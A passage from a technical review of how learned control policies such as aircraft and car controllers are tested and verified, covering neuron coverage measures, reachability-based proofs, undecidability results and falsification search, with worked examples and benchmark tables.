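Surprise adequacy compares the outputs of many neurons at once with those that the training data produced. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) describe two versions in *Input Distribution Coverage*. One measures the distance between the two sets of outputs, and the other estimates how likely the new outputs are, given the training data. In the simplest distance version, if the training data were only the first two tests, the third would have a surprise of about 0.29, its distance from the second. To turn surprise into coverage, the evaluator divides the range of surprise values into intervals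 and counts how many the tests reach.

Usman and colleagues applied several of these measures to TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line from a camera image, and to ResNet20, an image classifier. Each network had one fixed test set:

| Measure | TinyTaxiNet | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 67.65% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 52.94% | 13.99% |
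| K-multisection, k = 10 | 62.35% | 98.75% |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 43.54% | 71.16% |
| Boundary coverage | 2.01% | 5.55% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 27.60% | 24.66% |

The neuron coverage threshold alone can determine whether a test set looks thorough. When Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) raised it from 0.3 to 0.9 on a 54-layer classifier in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, coverage from the same images fell from 99.95 to 20.36 percent. The theory gives a regulator no basis for choosing between these figures.

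### Covering a learned map of the inputs

Meaningless inputs also activate neurons, so a tester can raise any of these scores with images that no camera would record. Dola and colleagues designed Input Distribution Coverage to avoid this. It measures coverage over a representation of valid inputs learned by a separate network, which is trained on the same data as the network under test.

That separate network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent dimensions, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them. In one example, the encoder reduced 4,096-pixel black-and-white images of simple shapes to six latent dimensions. Five of these roughly followed horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth carried only noise, and the method drops such dimensions.

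A filter removes test inputs that look unlike the training data before they are encoded. For each input, it briefly retrains an encoder on that input alone and measures how much more probable the input becomes under the model. A large increase indicates that the input is from outside the training distribution.

The evaluator then cuts each remaining latent dimension into intervals and counts combinations of them, just as t-way coverage does for listed conditions. With five dimensions and three intervals each, there are 90 pairs of intervals from different dimensions to cover. Combinations that hardly ever occur should not count towards the total. Training pushes the latent values towards a standard normal distribution, and when there are many dimensions, nearly all of its probability lies in a shell around the centre. The evaluator chooses how much of the distribution the shell must hold,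 say 95 percent for an ordinary system or 99.999 percent for a critical one, and leaves out combinations that lie entirely outside it.

Dola and colleagues report that test sets with higher scores contained more inputs that revealed faults. For an operating envelope, though, the filter may reject real conditions that an evaluator would want to test, such as a runway in unusual light, because the training data lacked them. The method also does not use the internals of the policy under test, so it cannot detect when the policy processes two similar inputs differently.

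### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks. Their tool took several networks trained for the same task and altered an input until the networks disagreed and inactive neurons became active. The resulting tests had 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But the errors are poor evidence that coverage helped, because the tool also searched for disagreement directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises this objection and attributes such errors mainly to adversarial search, which looks for small alterations that make a network fail.

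Full neuron coverage was also easy to reach. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly every neuron of a digit classifier. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), Sekhon and Fleming needed only two inputs to reach 100 percent on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, because most inputs activated all of its neurons. They found many more errors after reaching full coverage.

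*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is the largest direct test of the idea. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They started each set with 100 images and altered them using an attack algorithm, with a term added to its objective so that it raised neuron coverage as well as causing errors. Using two attacks and four coverage thresholds per network, they calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that caused an error. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

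Part of this may come from the design, because an attack with a second goal has less freedom to pursue the first. As the researchers gave coverage more weight, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 percent. This is still a problem for the measure, since a tester who sets out to maximise coverage makes the same trade-off. Unrealistic tests also raised coverage. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran DeepXplore and a similar tool on driving scenes, many of the resulting images were completely white but kept their original steering labels, so a "failure" on one of them is meaningless.

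*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared 100 image classifiers. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with an estimate of how much an input must be altered to change a network's answer. Retraining with inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make the networks more robust. The correlations were calculated using the same standard test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so they concern whether high coverage indicates a robust network. They do not show whether a test set with higher coverage is a better one.

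*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compares 200 test sets of 1,000 images each on one classifier. Sign-sign coverage, the stricter measure, correlated at −0.54 with the share of adversarial images in a set, so it did no better at picking out the sets with more inputs that make a network fail.

### Control policies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a network's output on a single image. A count of active neurons does not show whether an error will fade or grow when the network runs in closed loop.

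In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) studied two policies for a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The correlation between neuron coverage and reward was −0.06 for one policy and −0.56 for the other. The policy that activated 95 percent of its neurons during training later reached the goal in 42 percent of its test runs, while the policy that activated 86 percent reached it in 77 percent.

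*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites this work among its reasons to doubt that neuron coverage helps generate tests for such policies. But the evidence is thin. It covers two networks on one simple task, and a negative correlation between coverage and reward does not by itself count against the measure, because testers are looking for low reward. A better experiment would hold one trained policy fixed and check whether test sets with higher coverage expose more closed-loop failures.

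A few measures do take time into account. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several from FalsifAI, a 2023 tool that searches for failures of neural controllers. One of them counts neurons whose output rises or falls steadily, which can't be detected from a single time step.

### Choosing and ranking tests

Supporters of internal measures can concede that a high score proves nothing and still use the scores to choose tests. Even Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, and do not call it useless.

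The best recent support for this position comes from language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five transformer-based language models. Coverage reflected how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they represented different categories in 30 of 33. But it hardly distinguished failures from mere novelty, since inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs (4.56 percent more according to the abstract, 3.35 percent according to the introduction).

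A measure also needs fewer properties to rank tests than to decide when to stop testing. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that a stopping rule needs a score that never falls when tests are added, does not depend on their order and has a known maximum. They show that NLC, a leading newer measure based on how strongly neurons' outputs vary together, has none of these properties. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed counting only increases, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 percent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They still agree that NLC can be useful for guiding a program that generates tests.

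For an aircraft policy, this could mean running many simulations, recording the neurons' outputs, and choosing the runs whose outputs differ most for flight tests or expert review, which are more expensive. A search for failures can also use the policy's internal representation to make its attempts more varied. Neither use requires the evaluator to decide how much coverage is enough.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes measuring coverage of behaviour instead of neurons, by counting the hazardous interactions, rule violations and state changes that tests have exercised. It also recommends deliberately testing near the edges of any region already proven safe.

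## The case for proving safety over whole regions

A coverage score, whether it counts bins or neurons, describes only the points tested. Supporters of formal verification conclude that more sampling cannot close the gaps between those points, and that evaluators need a single argument that holds for every point in a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that safety-critical uses of learned policies need guarantees that testing alone cannot give.

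Such an argument is possible because a trained network is a fully known mathematical function. Its weights are fixed numbers, and its neurons apply simple functions such as the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the evaluator also has equations for the aircraft's motion, the whole closed loop is a formula, and the evaluator can bound its outputs over an interval of inputs. A proof for speeds from 9 to 11 metres per second covers every speed in that range.

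A condition that stays fixed during a run, such as the aircraft's mass, enters the calculation as an extra, constant state variable. A condition that may vary enters as a disturbance, which can take any allowed value at every instant. The oscillator that failed only when θ changed over time could not have been proved safe with θ treated as a disturbance, because the proof would have to cover those changes.

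### Following a set of states forward

Forward reachability is the most common method. Write x for the state of the system, π for the policy and f for the physical model, so that the next state is f(x, π(x)). The reachable set after t + 1 steps is then

X(t + 1) = { f(x, π(x)) : x in X(t) }.

Nobody can calculate these sets exactly for most aircraft or cars, so verification tools calculate over-approximations, which surely contain the true sets but may be larger. The procedure has four steps:

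1. Choose a starting set, for example every state with a speed of 9 to 11 metres per second and a pitch angle within one degree of level.
2. Calculate bounds on the policy's output that hold for every state in the set.
3. Put the states and outputs through the physical model, with every allowed disturbance, and enclose the results in a new set.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, return to step 2 with the new set, and continue until the end of the time horizon.

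If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the policy is safe from every state in the starting set for that number of steps. An overlap does not prove that the policy is unsafe, because it may lie entirely in the extra space that the over-approximation added.

A one-neuron policy shows how quickly this extra space can grow. Suppose a physical model doubles the state at each step and adds the policy's action, and the policy outputs −ReLU(x). The next state is then

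next x = 2x − ReLU(x).

Suppose x starts anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and must stay below 2. For any positive x, the formula gives 2x − x = x, so the true set never changes and the requirement always holds.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a formula, calculates the range of each part separately and then combines the extremes:

| Step | Range of 2x | Range of ReLU(x) | Computed range of next x | Width |
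|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 0.1 to 1.9 | −1.7 to 3.7 | 5.4 |

The lower end after the first step, 0.7, is 1.8 minus 1.1. It combines the motion of a system at 0.9 with the action the policy takes at 1.1, but the system can't be in both states at once. Each step repeats this mistake and triples the width of the computed set. After three steps the set extends past 2, so the proof fails even though the system is safe.

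### Keeping the state and the action linked

Better methods record how the action depends on the state. Zonotope methods do this by writing every quantity in terms of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x = 1 + 0.1e, where e is one of these variables. Then 2x = 2 + 0.2e and ReLU(x) = 1 + 0.1e, so 2x − ReLU(x) = 1 + 0.1e, which ranges over exactly the true set.

A star set also uses shared variables but can place linear constraints on them. This lets a tool split a set in two where a neuron switches on and follow each piece without error, but the number of pieces can grow at every neuron that switches.

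Taylor models handle curved dynamics better. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) describes a Taylor model as a polynomial approximation together with an interval guaranteed to contain its error. The polynomial is written in terms of the starting state, so subtracting two polynomials cancels the terms they share, but the error intervals do not cancel. If those intervals grow large, the method degrades to plain interval arithmetic. One remedy, shrink wrapping, replaces the polynomial and its error with a new polynomial whose range contains both. The new set may be larger at first, but later steps can again track it without an error interval.

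Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verification tool that Li and colleagues describe, encloses every nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the lines are

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If x ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 in the example, the upper line is 0.75x + 0.075. The next state therefore lies between 1.25x − 0.075 and (2 − α)x. With α = 1 this gives a range of −0.2 to 0.3, which happens to be exact. With α = 0 the range is −0.2 to 0.6, and plain interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 0.6. The tool can search for the values of α that give the tightest result, which matters when a network has thousands of neurons.

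When the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the starting set. Even plain interval arithmetic can prove the example safe for three steps if the evaluator first cuts the starting range of 0.9 to 1.1 into ten pieces. After three steps, each piece is 0.54 wide, and together the pieces cover only 0.64 to 1.36. But each further step requires three times as many pieces for the same precision. In a system with several state variables, the evaluator may also have to cut along every one of them.

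Alpha-beta-CROWN limits this growth by splitting only the pieces it has not yet settled. It cuts each piece along its longest side or the variable that most affects the bound, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Before splitting, it searches for a counterexample, a state that breaks the requirement. It returns "verified", "falsified", or, if time runs out, "unknown".

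Errors also build up when a tool encloses the result in a new box after every step. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, reduce this by solving for several steps together. They express the policy and the physical model as one optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables for whether each neuron is on. According to the paper, such methods are more precise but much slower than methods that pass a set from one step to the next, which can handle more state variables.

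### Working backwards from failure

Forward analysis calculates which states the closed loop could reach from one starting set. To find which parts of an envelope are safe, an evaluator can instead start with the unsafe states and calculate which states could lead to them.

In the one-neuron example, the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 2. The next state is at least 2 only if x is already at least 2, so going back any number of steps from the unsafe states adds no new ones. A run that starts below 2 therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

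Disturbances complicate the analysis because the same state may lead to failure under one gust but not another. To prove that the system avoids failure, the evaluator needs a set that contains every state from which it may fail, and this set can safely include extra states. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires a set containing only states from which it must arrive whatever the disturbance, so this set can safely omit some of those states but cannot include any others.

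Running a network in reverse is hard because many inputs can give the same output. Akinwande and colleagues start with the whole operating domain, the region over which they want to certify the system, and calculate a box that contains every predecessor of the unsafe states. They then treat this box as the domain and repeat the calculation, because their approximations are tighter on a smaller region.

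A test of the new method used a simplified aircraft with six state variables and worked back five steps from a small unsafe set. An earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, produced a box that filled about 63 percent of the operating domain, which would be of little use to an evaluator. The new method's box filled about 0.02 percent, making it smaller by a factor of more than 2,900. Both boxes are valid answers to the same question, though part of the difference comes from a time limit that the earlier tool often hit.

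The full strategy, FABRIC, follows the starting set forward for most of the horizon and the unsafe states backward for the rest, then checks whether the two sets overlap.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backwards, but calculates a number for every state instead of a set. Let l(x) be the margin at a single instant, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Let V(x, t) be the worst margin that a run passing through state x at time t can have from then on, under the worst disturbance. At the end of the horizon V equals l. At each earlier step,

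V(x, t) = min( l(x), worst V(next x, t + 1) ),

where "worst" means the lowest value that any allowed disturbance can produce. In continuous time this rule becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name. The failure region consists of the starting states at which V is zero or negative. A test campaign measures the margin at n points, whereas V gives a worst-case margin over the whole region.

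*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compared this approach with NNV, a tool based on star sets. The test case was a rover that had to avoid a single obstacle, with three state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi method's over a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.

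The Hamilton-Jacobi method scales poorly with the number of state variables. Programs usually store V on a grid, and at a hundred points per axis, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion. Programs also have to approximate V between the grid points. A finer grid makes the result more accurate, but a standard grid program, unlike a set-based tool, can still classify an unsafe state as safe.

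The rover study also gives direct evidence that sampling can miss unsafe states. For a second controller, which plans its route by optimisation, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random errors in the rover's estimate of its own position and heading. The results settled after a tenth of the runs but still missed many unsafe states that the worst-case Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found. From those states, the rover crashes only if the errors follow a harmful sequence from one moment to the next, which random draws rarely produce. How much these states matter depends on whether real errors could follow such a sequence.

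### What the tools can handle

Akinwande and colleagues timed their methods on three systems adapted from the ARCH competition, a regular event for tools that verify control systems. All three policies are neural networks trained to imitate a conventional controller, in three sizes each. The times below are for proving that the system avoids the unsafe states, on a desktop processor:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the policy | Horizon | Forward analysis only | FABRIC |
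|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 3, with 50 to 200 neurons each | 20 steps, 2 s | 2 to 3 s | 6 to 9 s |
| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 1, with 250 to 1,000 neurons | 50 steps, 10 s | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 260 to 409 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3, with 32 to 128 neurons each | 10 steps, 1 s | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 3,459 to 4,182 s |

A single forward run can also show that the system reaches its goal, while FABRIC needs a second run to show this. Counting both runs, FABRIC is still two to three times faster on most versions of the car, but it takes up to about twice as long on the aircraft.

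These proofs cover very small starting sets. The car starts within a square 0.05 units wide, in a domain 24 units across, and its heading may vary by only 0.01 radians. Covering every position and heading at that one speed would require about 145 million such boxes. At 260 seconds each, the proofs would take one computer almost 1,200 years. Larger boxes may be provable in easier parts of the domain, and many computers can share the work, but at the published times, proving safety over a whole envelope is still far from practical.

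Le and colleagues report an even more extreme case. Their controllers choose each action with several steps of gradient descent, an optimisation method, instead of a neural network. Analysing five seconds of flight by a two-dimensional quadcopter, which has six state variables, took 4,237 seconds. Analysing a cart balancing a pole, which has only four, took 19,570 seconds. The quadcopter's starting position could vary by a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction, and the cart's by a tenth of a millimetre in total, so each proof covers hardly more than a single test would.

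Verification tools can handle far larger networks when there is no closed loop. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, mostly on questions about a single pass through a network. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the questions about it concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images.

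The competition's closest match to an operating envelope was cersyve, a set of nine control tasks in which a tool had to prove a property over an entire bounded state space. The systems had two to six state variables, and the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A tool's record on huge networks is therefore a poor guide to whether it can cover an envelope, because the size of the region matters at least as much as the size of the network.

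Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition, settling 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one design, which combines linear bounds with repeated splitting on graphics processors.

The last-placed tool, SobolBox, provides an unintended test of sampling. It spreads sample points evenly over the input region, improves the most extreme ones with an optimiser, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. The organisers counted 55 of its results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. When they rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth, so that counterexamples very close to the limit also counted, that number rose to 437. No other tool exceeded 20 under either rule.

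The organisers introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples broke the requirement on one computer but not on another that rounded calculations differently. When the margin is that close to zero, whether a network meets its requirement depends on the hardware.

### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof of safety for 50 steps does not rule out a failure on step 51. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no tool can decide, for every policy and physical model, whether the system will ever reach an unsafe state.

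The proof shows that a small network in a closed loop can run any computer program. It uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is two whole-number counters. A program is a numbered list of instructions of four kinds: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, and stop. Given a suitable program, the machine can carry out any computation. Computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it eventually stops.

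Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line and the values of the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network that takes these three numbers as input and outputs the three numbers that follow after one instruction. Subtracting one without going below zero is itself a ReLU, max(0, c − 1). The network also has to recognise which line it is on, and a few more ReLUs suffice. For example,

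ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

equals 1 when the line number p is k, and 0 for every other whole number.

The physical model only passes the network's output back as its next input. The system starts from the single state (0, 0, 0), and a state is unsafe if its line number is that of the stop instruction, so the system reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program stops. A tool that could always decide whether a policy is safe could therefore decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, so considering only small policies or simple machines does not avoid the problem.

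The theorem is less damaging in practice than it may appear. It rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular policy may still have a short proof, as the one-neuron example does. The construction also lets the counters grow without limit, which no real envelope allows. Bounding the values only partly avoids the problem, however, since Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability result for networks whose neurons cannot output more than 1.

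For many systems, the theorem no longer applies once the horizon is limited. If the physical model is piecewise linear, a tool can determine exactly whether a failure can occur within one step, then two, then three. It will eventually find any failure that exists, but on a safe system it will run until someone stops it. Each check can still be slow. Verifying even a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

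The main way to guarantee a property for all time is to find a certificate. A barrier function h certifies safety because it is negative at every unsafe state and the closed loop never takes the system from a state where h is zero or positive to one where h is negative. In the one-neuron example, h(x) = 1.1 − x works because whenever x is at most 1.1, the next x is too. In continuous time, the second condition holds if h never falls faster than αh for some positive constant α, because h can then approach zero but not cross it.

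A Lyapunov function certifies stability by acting like a measure of energy that falls at every step until the system settles at its target. For either kind of certificate, the tool has to check only one step, or one instant, over a whole region, and safety or stability for all later times follows by repetition.

Developers first have to find a function that can serve as the safety certificate. They often train a second network for this purpose and then check it with a tool such as alpha-beta-CROWN, as in the cersyve tasks. If the check fails, the policy may still be safe, and another certificate might prove it.

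### What a proof leaves open

A failed proof generally does not show whether the policy is unsafe, so an evaluator may spend hours of computing and learn nothing about it. The usual remedy is to refine the bounds and search for a counterexample at the same time. One of the two usually succeeds on small problems, but a large problem may exhaust the time limit first.

Developers can also train the policy to be easier to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds. Li and colleagues report that a policy for a two-dimensional quadrotor trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. An independent evaluator who receives a finished policy cannot do this.

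Proving safety over a region is even harder when the policy takes camera images as input. To bound the policy's output at two metres left of a runway's centre line, the evaluator needs to know which images the camera could produce there, and nobody can write down that set for all lighting and weather.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the network's errors instead of modelling the camera. They studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a network to estimate its distance and angle from the centre line. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then assumed that the errors could take the worst values within a chosen bound at every moment. They could prove that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway for 20 seconds when the bound covered 99.68 percent of the measured errors, but not when it covered 99.7 percent. The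 result therefore depends on a few of the worst images, and on whether the simulator's images resemble those of a real camera.

Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. One VNN-COMP task joins an image generator to a taxiing controller. The combined network takes four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then prove properties over ranges of these inputs. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

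Even without a camera, a proof applies to equations that model the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. An evaluator can allow for this by adding a disturbance to the model, but a larger disturbance makes the reachable sets grow faster and the proof harder. In the FABRIC experiments, the car's model includes only a tiny disturbance to its speed, and the aircraft's model includes none.

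A proof can also miss unsafe states between time steps. The FABRIC models calculate the state only at the end of each step. At its starting speed, the car moves 0.3 units per step, and the unsafe square is 0.4 units across, so the car could cut across a corner of the square between two calculated positions that are both outside it. Taylor models and Hamilton-Jacobi methods can cover the states between steps by treating time as continuous, but the calculation is harder.

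## The case for searching for failures

Proving safety over a whole envelope is still impractical for most learned policies, so evaluators usually rely on a limited number of simulated runs. Falsification uses an optimiser to search for an operating point at which the policy breaks its requirement. Its supporters argue that the runs should go where the policy looks weakest. If failures occupy only a small part of the envelope, an evenly spread test set uses nearly all its runs on conditions the policy handles easily. An optimiser uses the results so far to pick the next condition, as DLR's did on HAP-ALPHA.

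A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass, because anyone can repeat the simulation and watch the policy fail. This proves only that the policy fails in the simulator, so engineers still have to check that the real machine would behave the same way.

### Turning a requirement into a margin

Testers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Four rules turn a formula and a recorded run into a margin:

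- A comparison gives the distance to the limit at each moment. For "speed below 120", this is 120 minus the speed.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over the stated period.
- "Eventually" takes the highest value, because the run has to meet the condition only once.
- "And" takes the lower of two margins.

One of the policies that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* steers a car along a road. The car's heading η must stay within 90 degrees of the road's direction, and its distance d from the centre line must stay below 2 metres:

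always ( |η| < 90 and |d| < 2 ).

Suppose a short run gives these four readings:

| Time step | Heading | Distance from centre line | Heading margin | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 0.2 m | 80 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 25° | 0.8 m | 65 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 40° | 1.7 m | 50 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 30° | 1.4 m | 60 | 0.6 |

The lowest heading margin is 50 and the lowest distance margin is 0.3, so the margin of the whole run is 0.3.

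The overall margin mixes degrees with metres, so it can miss a run that comes close to failure. The car could turn almost sideways, cutting the heading margin from 50 degrees to 1, and the overall margin would still be 0.3. An optimiser would therefore not rank that run as any closer to failure. Dividing each margin by its limit puts the two on the same scale, so the original heading margin becomes 0.56 and the distance margin becomes 0.15.

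### Lowering the margin

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a search on a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. It goes as follows:

1. Describe each candidate run with a few numbers. Here these are seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so the search space has ten dimensions.
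2. Simulate a candidate and calculate its margin.
3. Pass the margin to the optimiser, which proposes another candidate.
4. Stop when a margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reached 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reached 120.2, a margin of about −0.2, so that run failed. Under a plain pass/fail measure, the first run would have counted as no closer to failure than a run in which the car never moved.

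Optimisers differ in how they choose the next candidate. Random search chooses it without using earlier results. If the failure region takes up a share v of the search space, n random candidates all miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. If the region takes up 0.1 percent of the space, 1,500 candidates all miss it 22 percent of the time.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the margins measured so far. The surrogate gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty at every untested point, and the optimiser picks the point where the margin could plausibly be lowest. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.5 ± 0.05 at 10 metres per second and 0.6 ± 0.3 at 11.8. Subtracting twice the uncertainty gives 0.4 and 0.0, so the next run is at 11.8, even though the predicted margin there is higher. The method suits slow simulators, but fitting a useful surrogate becomes harder as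 dimensions are added.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the search space. It draws a batch of candidates, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those with the lowest margins. It needs no surrogate and works well when margins are irregular, though it usually takes more runs than methods that use one.

Tools can also use more knowledge of the system. FReaK learns a linear surrogate of the whole closed loop, calculates the surrogate's reachable sets, solves for the input with the lowest margin, and then tries that input on the real simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the optimiser. Their prompts named the inputs and outputs, so the model could infer that more throttle means more speed.

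They compared tools on 21 requirements from the ARCH competition, all of which a system is known to break. Each competition tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations, and the language model had ten attempts of up to 100. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, after the comma, the average number of simulations they took:

| Requirement | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
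|---|---|---|---|
| Car's engine speed (AT2) | 10, 7.6 | 10, 2.1 | 10, 1.0 |
| Car's road speed (AT1) | 0 | 10, 4.8 | 10, 1.0 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground (F16) | 0 | 10, 1.0 | 10, 1.0 |
| Neural network controller (NN) | 10, 38.6 | 10, 2.0 | 1, 97.0 |
| The same controller, another requirement (NNx) | 0 | 10, 192.3 | 10, 1.0 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller (SC) | 0 | 10, 45.1 | 0 |

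These figures also suggest that failures occupy a small part of the envelope for some requirements but not others. Random search violated the engine-speed requirement after 7.6 simulations on average, which implies that failures fill about 13 percent of that search space. On the F-16, it found no violation in ten attempts totaling 15,000 simulations, so failures probably fill less than 0.02 percent of that space. Random search succeeded in every attempt on 12 of the 21 requirements and never succeeded on six. The advantage of a guided search therefore depends heavily on the requirement, and the evaluator does not know the size of the failure region beforehand.

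A tool's performance on one requirement is also a poor guide to its performance on another. The language model needed the fewest simulations, or tied for the fewest, on 14 requirements but found no failures on four. On the NN requirement, it found a failure in only one of ten attempts, while random search found one in every attempt, using an average of 39 simulations.

### Searching over sequences of disturbances

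Many failures require a series of unlucky events, such as several gusts in the wrong order. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the tester as a second policy, which chooses a disturbance at every time step and learns by reinforcement learning to make the first policy fail. Its reward is

- log p(x) at each step, where p(x) is the probability density of the chosen disturbance x;
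- a bonus at the end if the run fails;
- minus the miss distance at the end if it does not.

The miss distance guides the search towards failure, as a margin does. The logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's likelihood, so among failing sequences the search favours the most likely one. For example, a failing sequence of three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each has a likelihood of 0.001, so it ranks above one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, which has a likelihood of 0.00025. Without the likelihood term, an optimiser might report only that a car crashes when another driver swerves into it at the last moment, which no policy could prevent.

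Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The search controlled what the pilots did when they had no advisory to follow. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and divides its runs between promising branches and branches it has rarely tried. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, it found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an advisory. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, which pilots do not normally do. Even the most likely failure a search finds may therefore be improbable.

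A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one of them fails. An evaluator could use this to check whether retraining a policy has introduced new failures.

Reinforcement learning does not always repay its complexity. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that their method, MORLOT, found more violations than random search when testing TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. MORLOT controls the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and the weather. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 20 four-hour runs per method on each of three routes. The average numbers of violations per run were almost the same:

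| Route | MORLOT | Random search | Random search, collision sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

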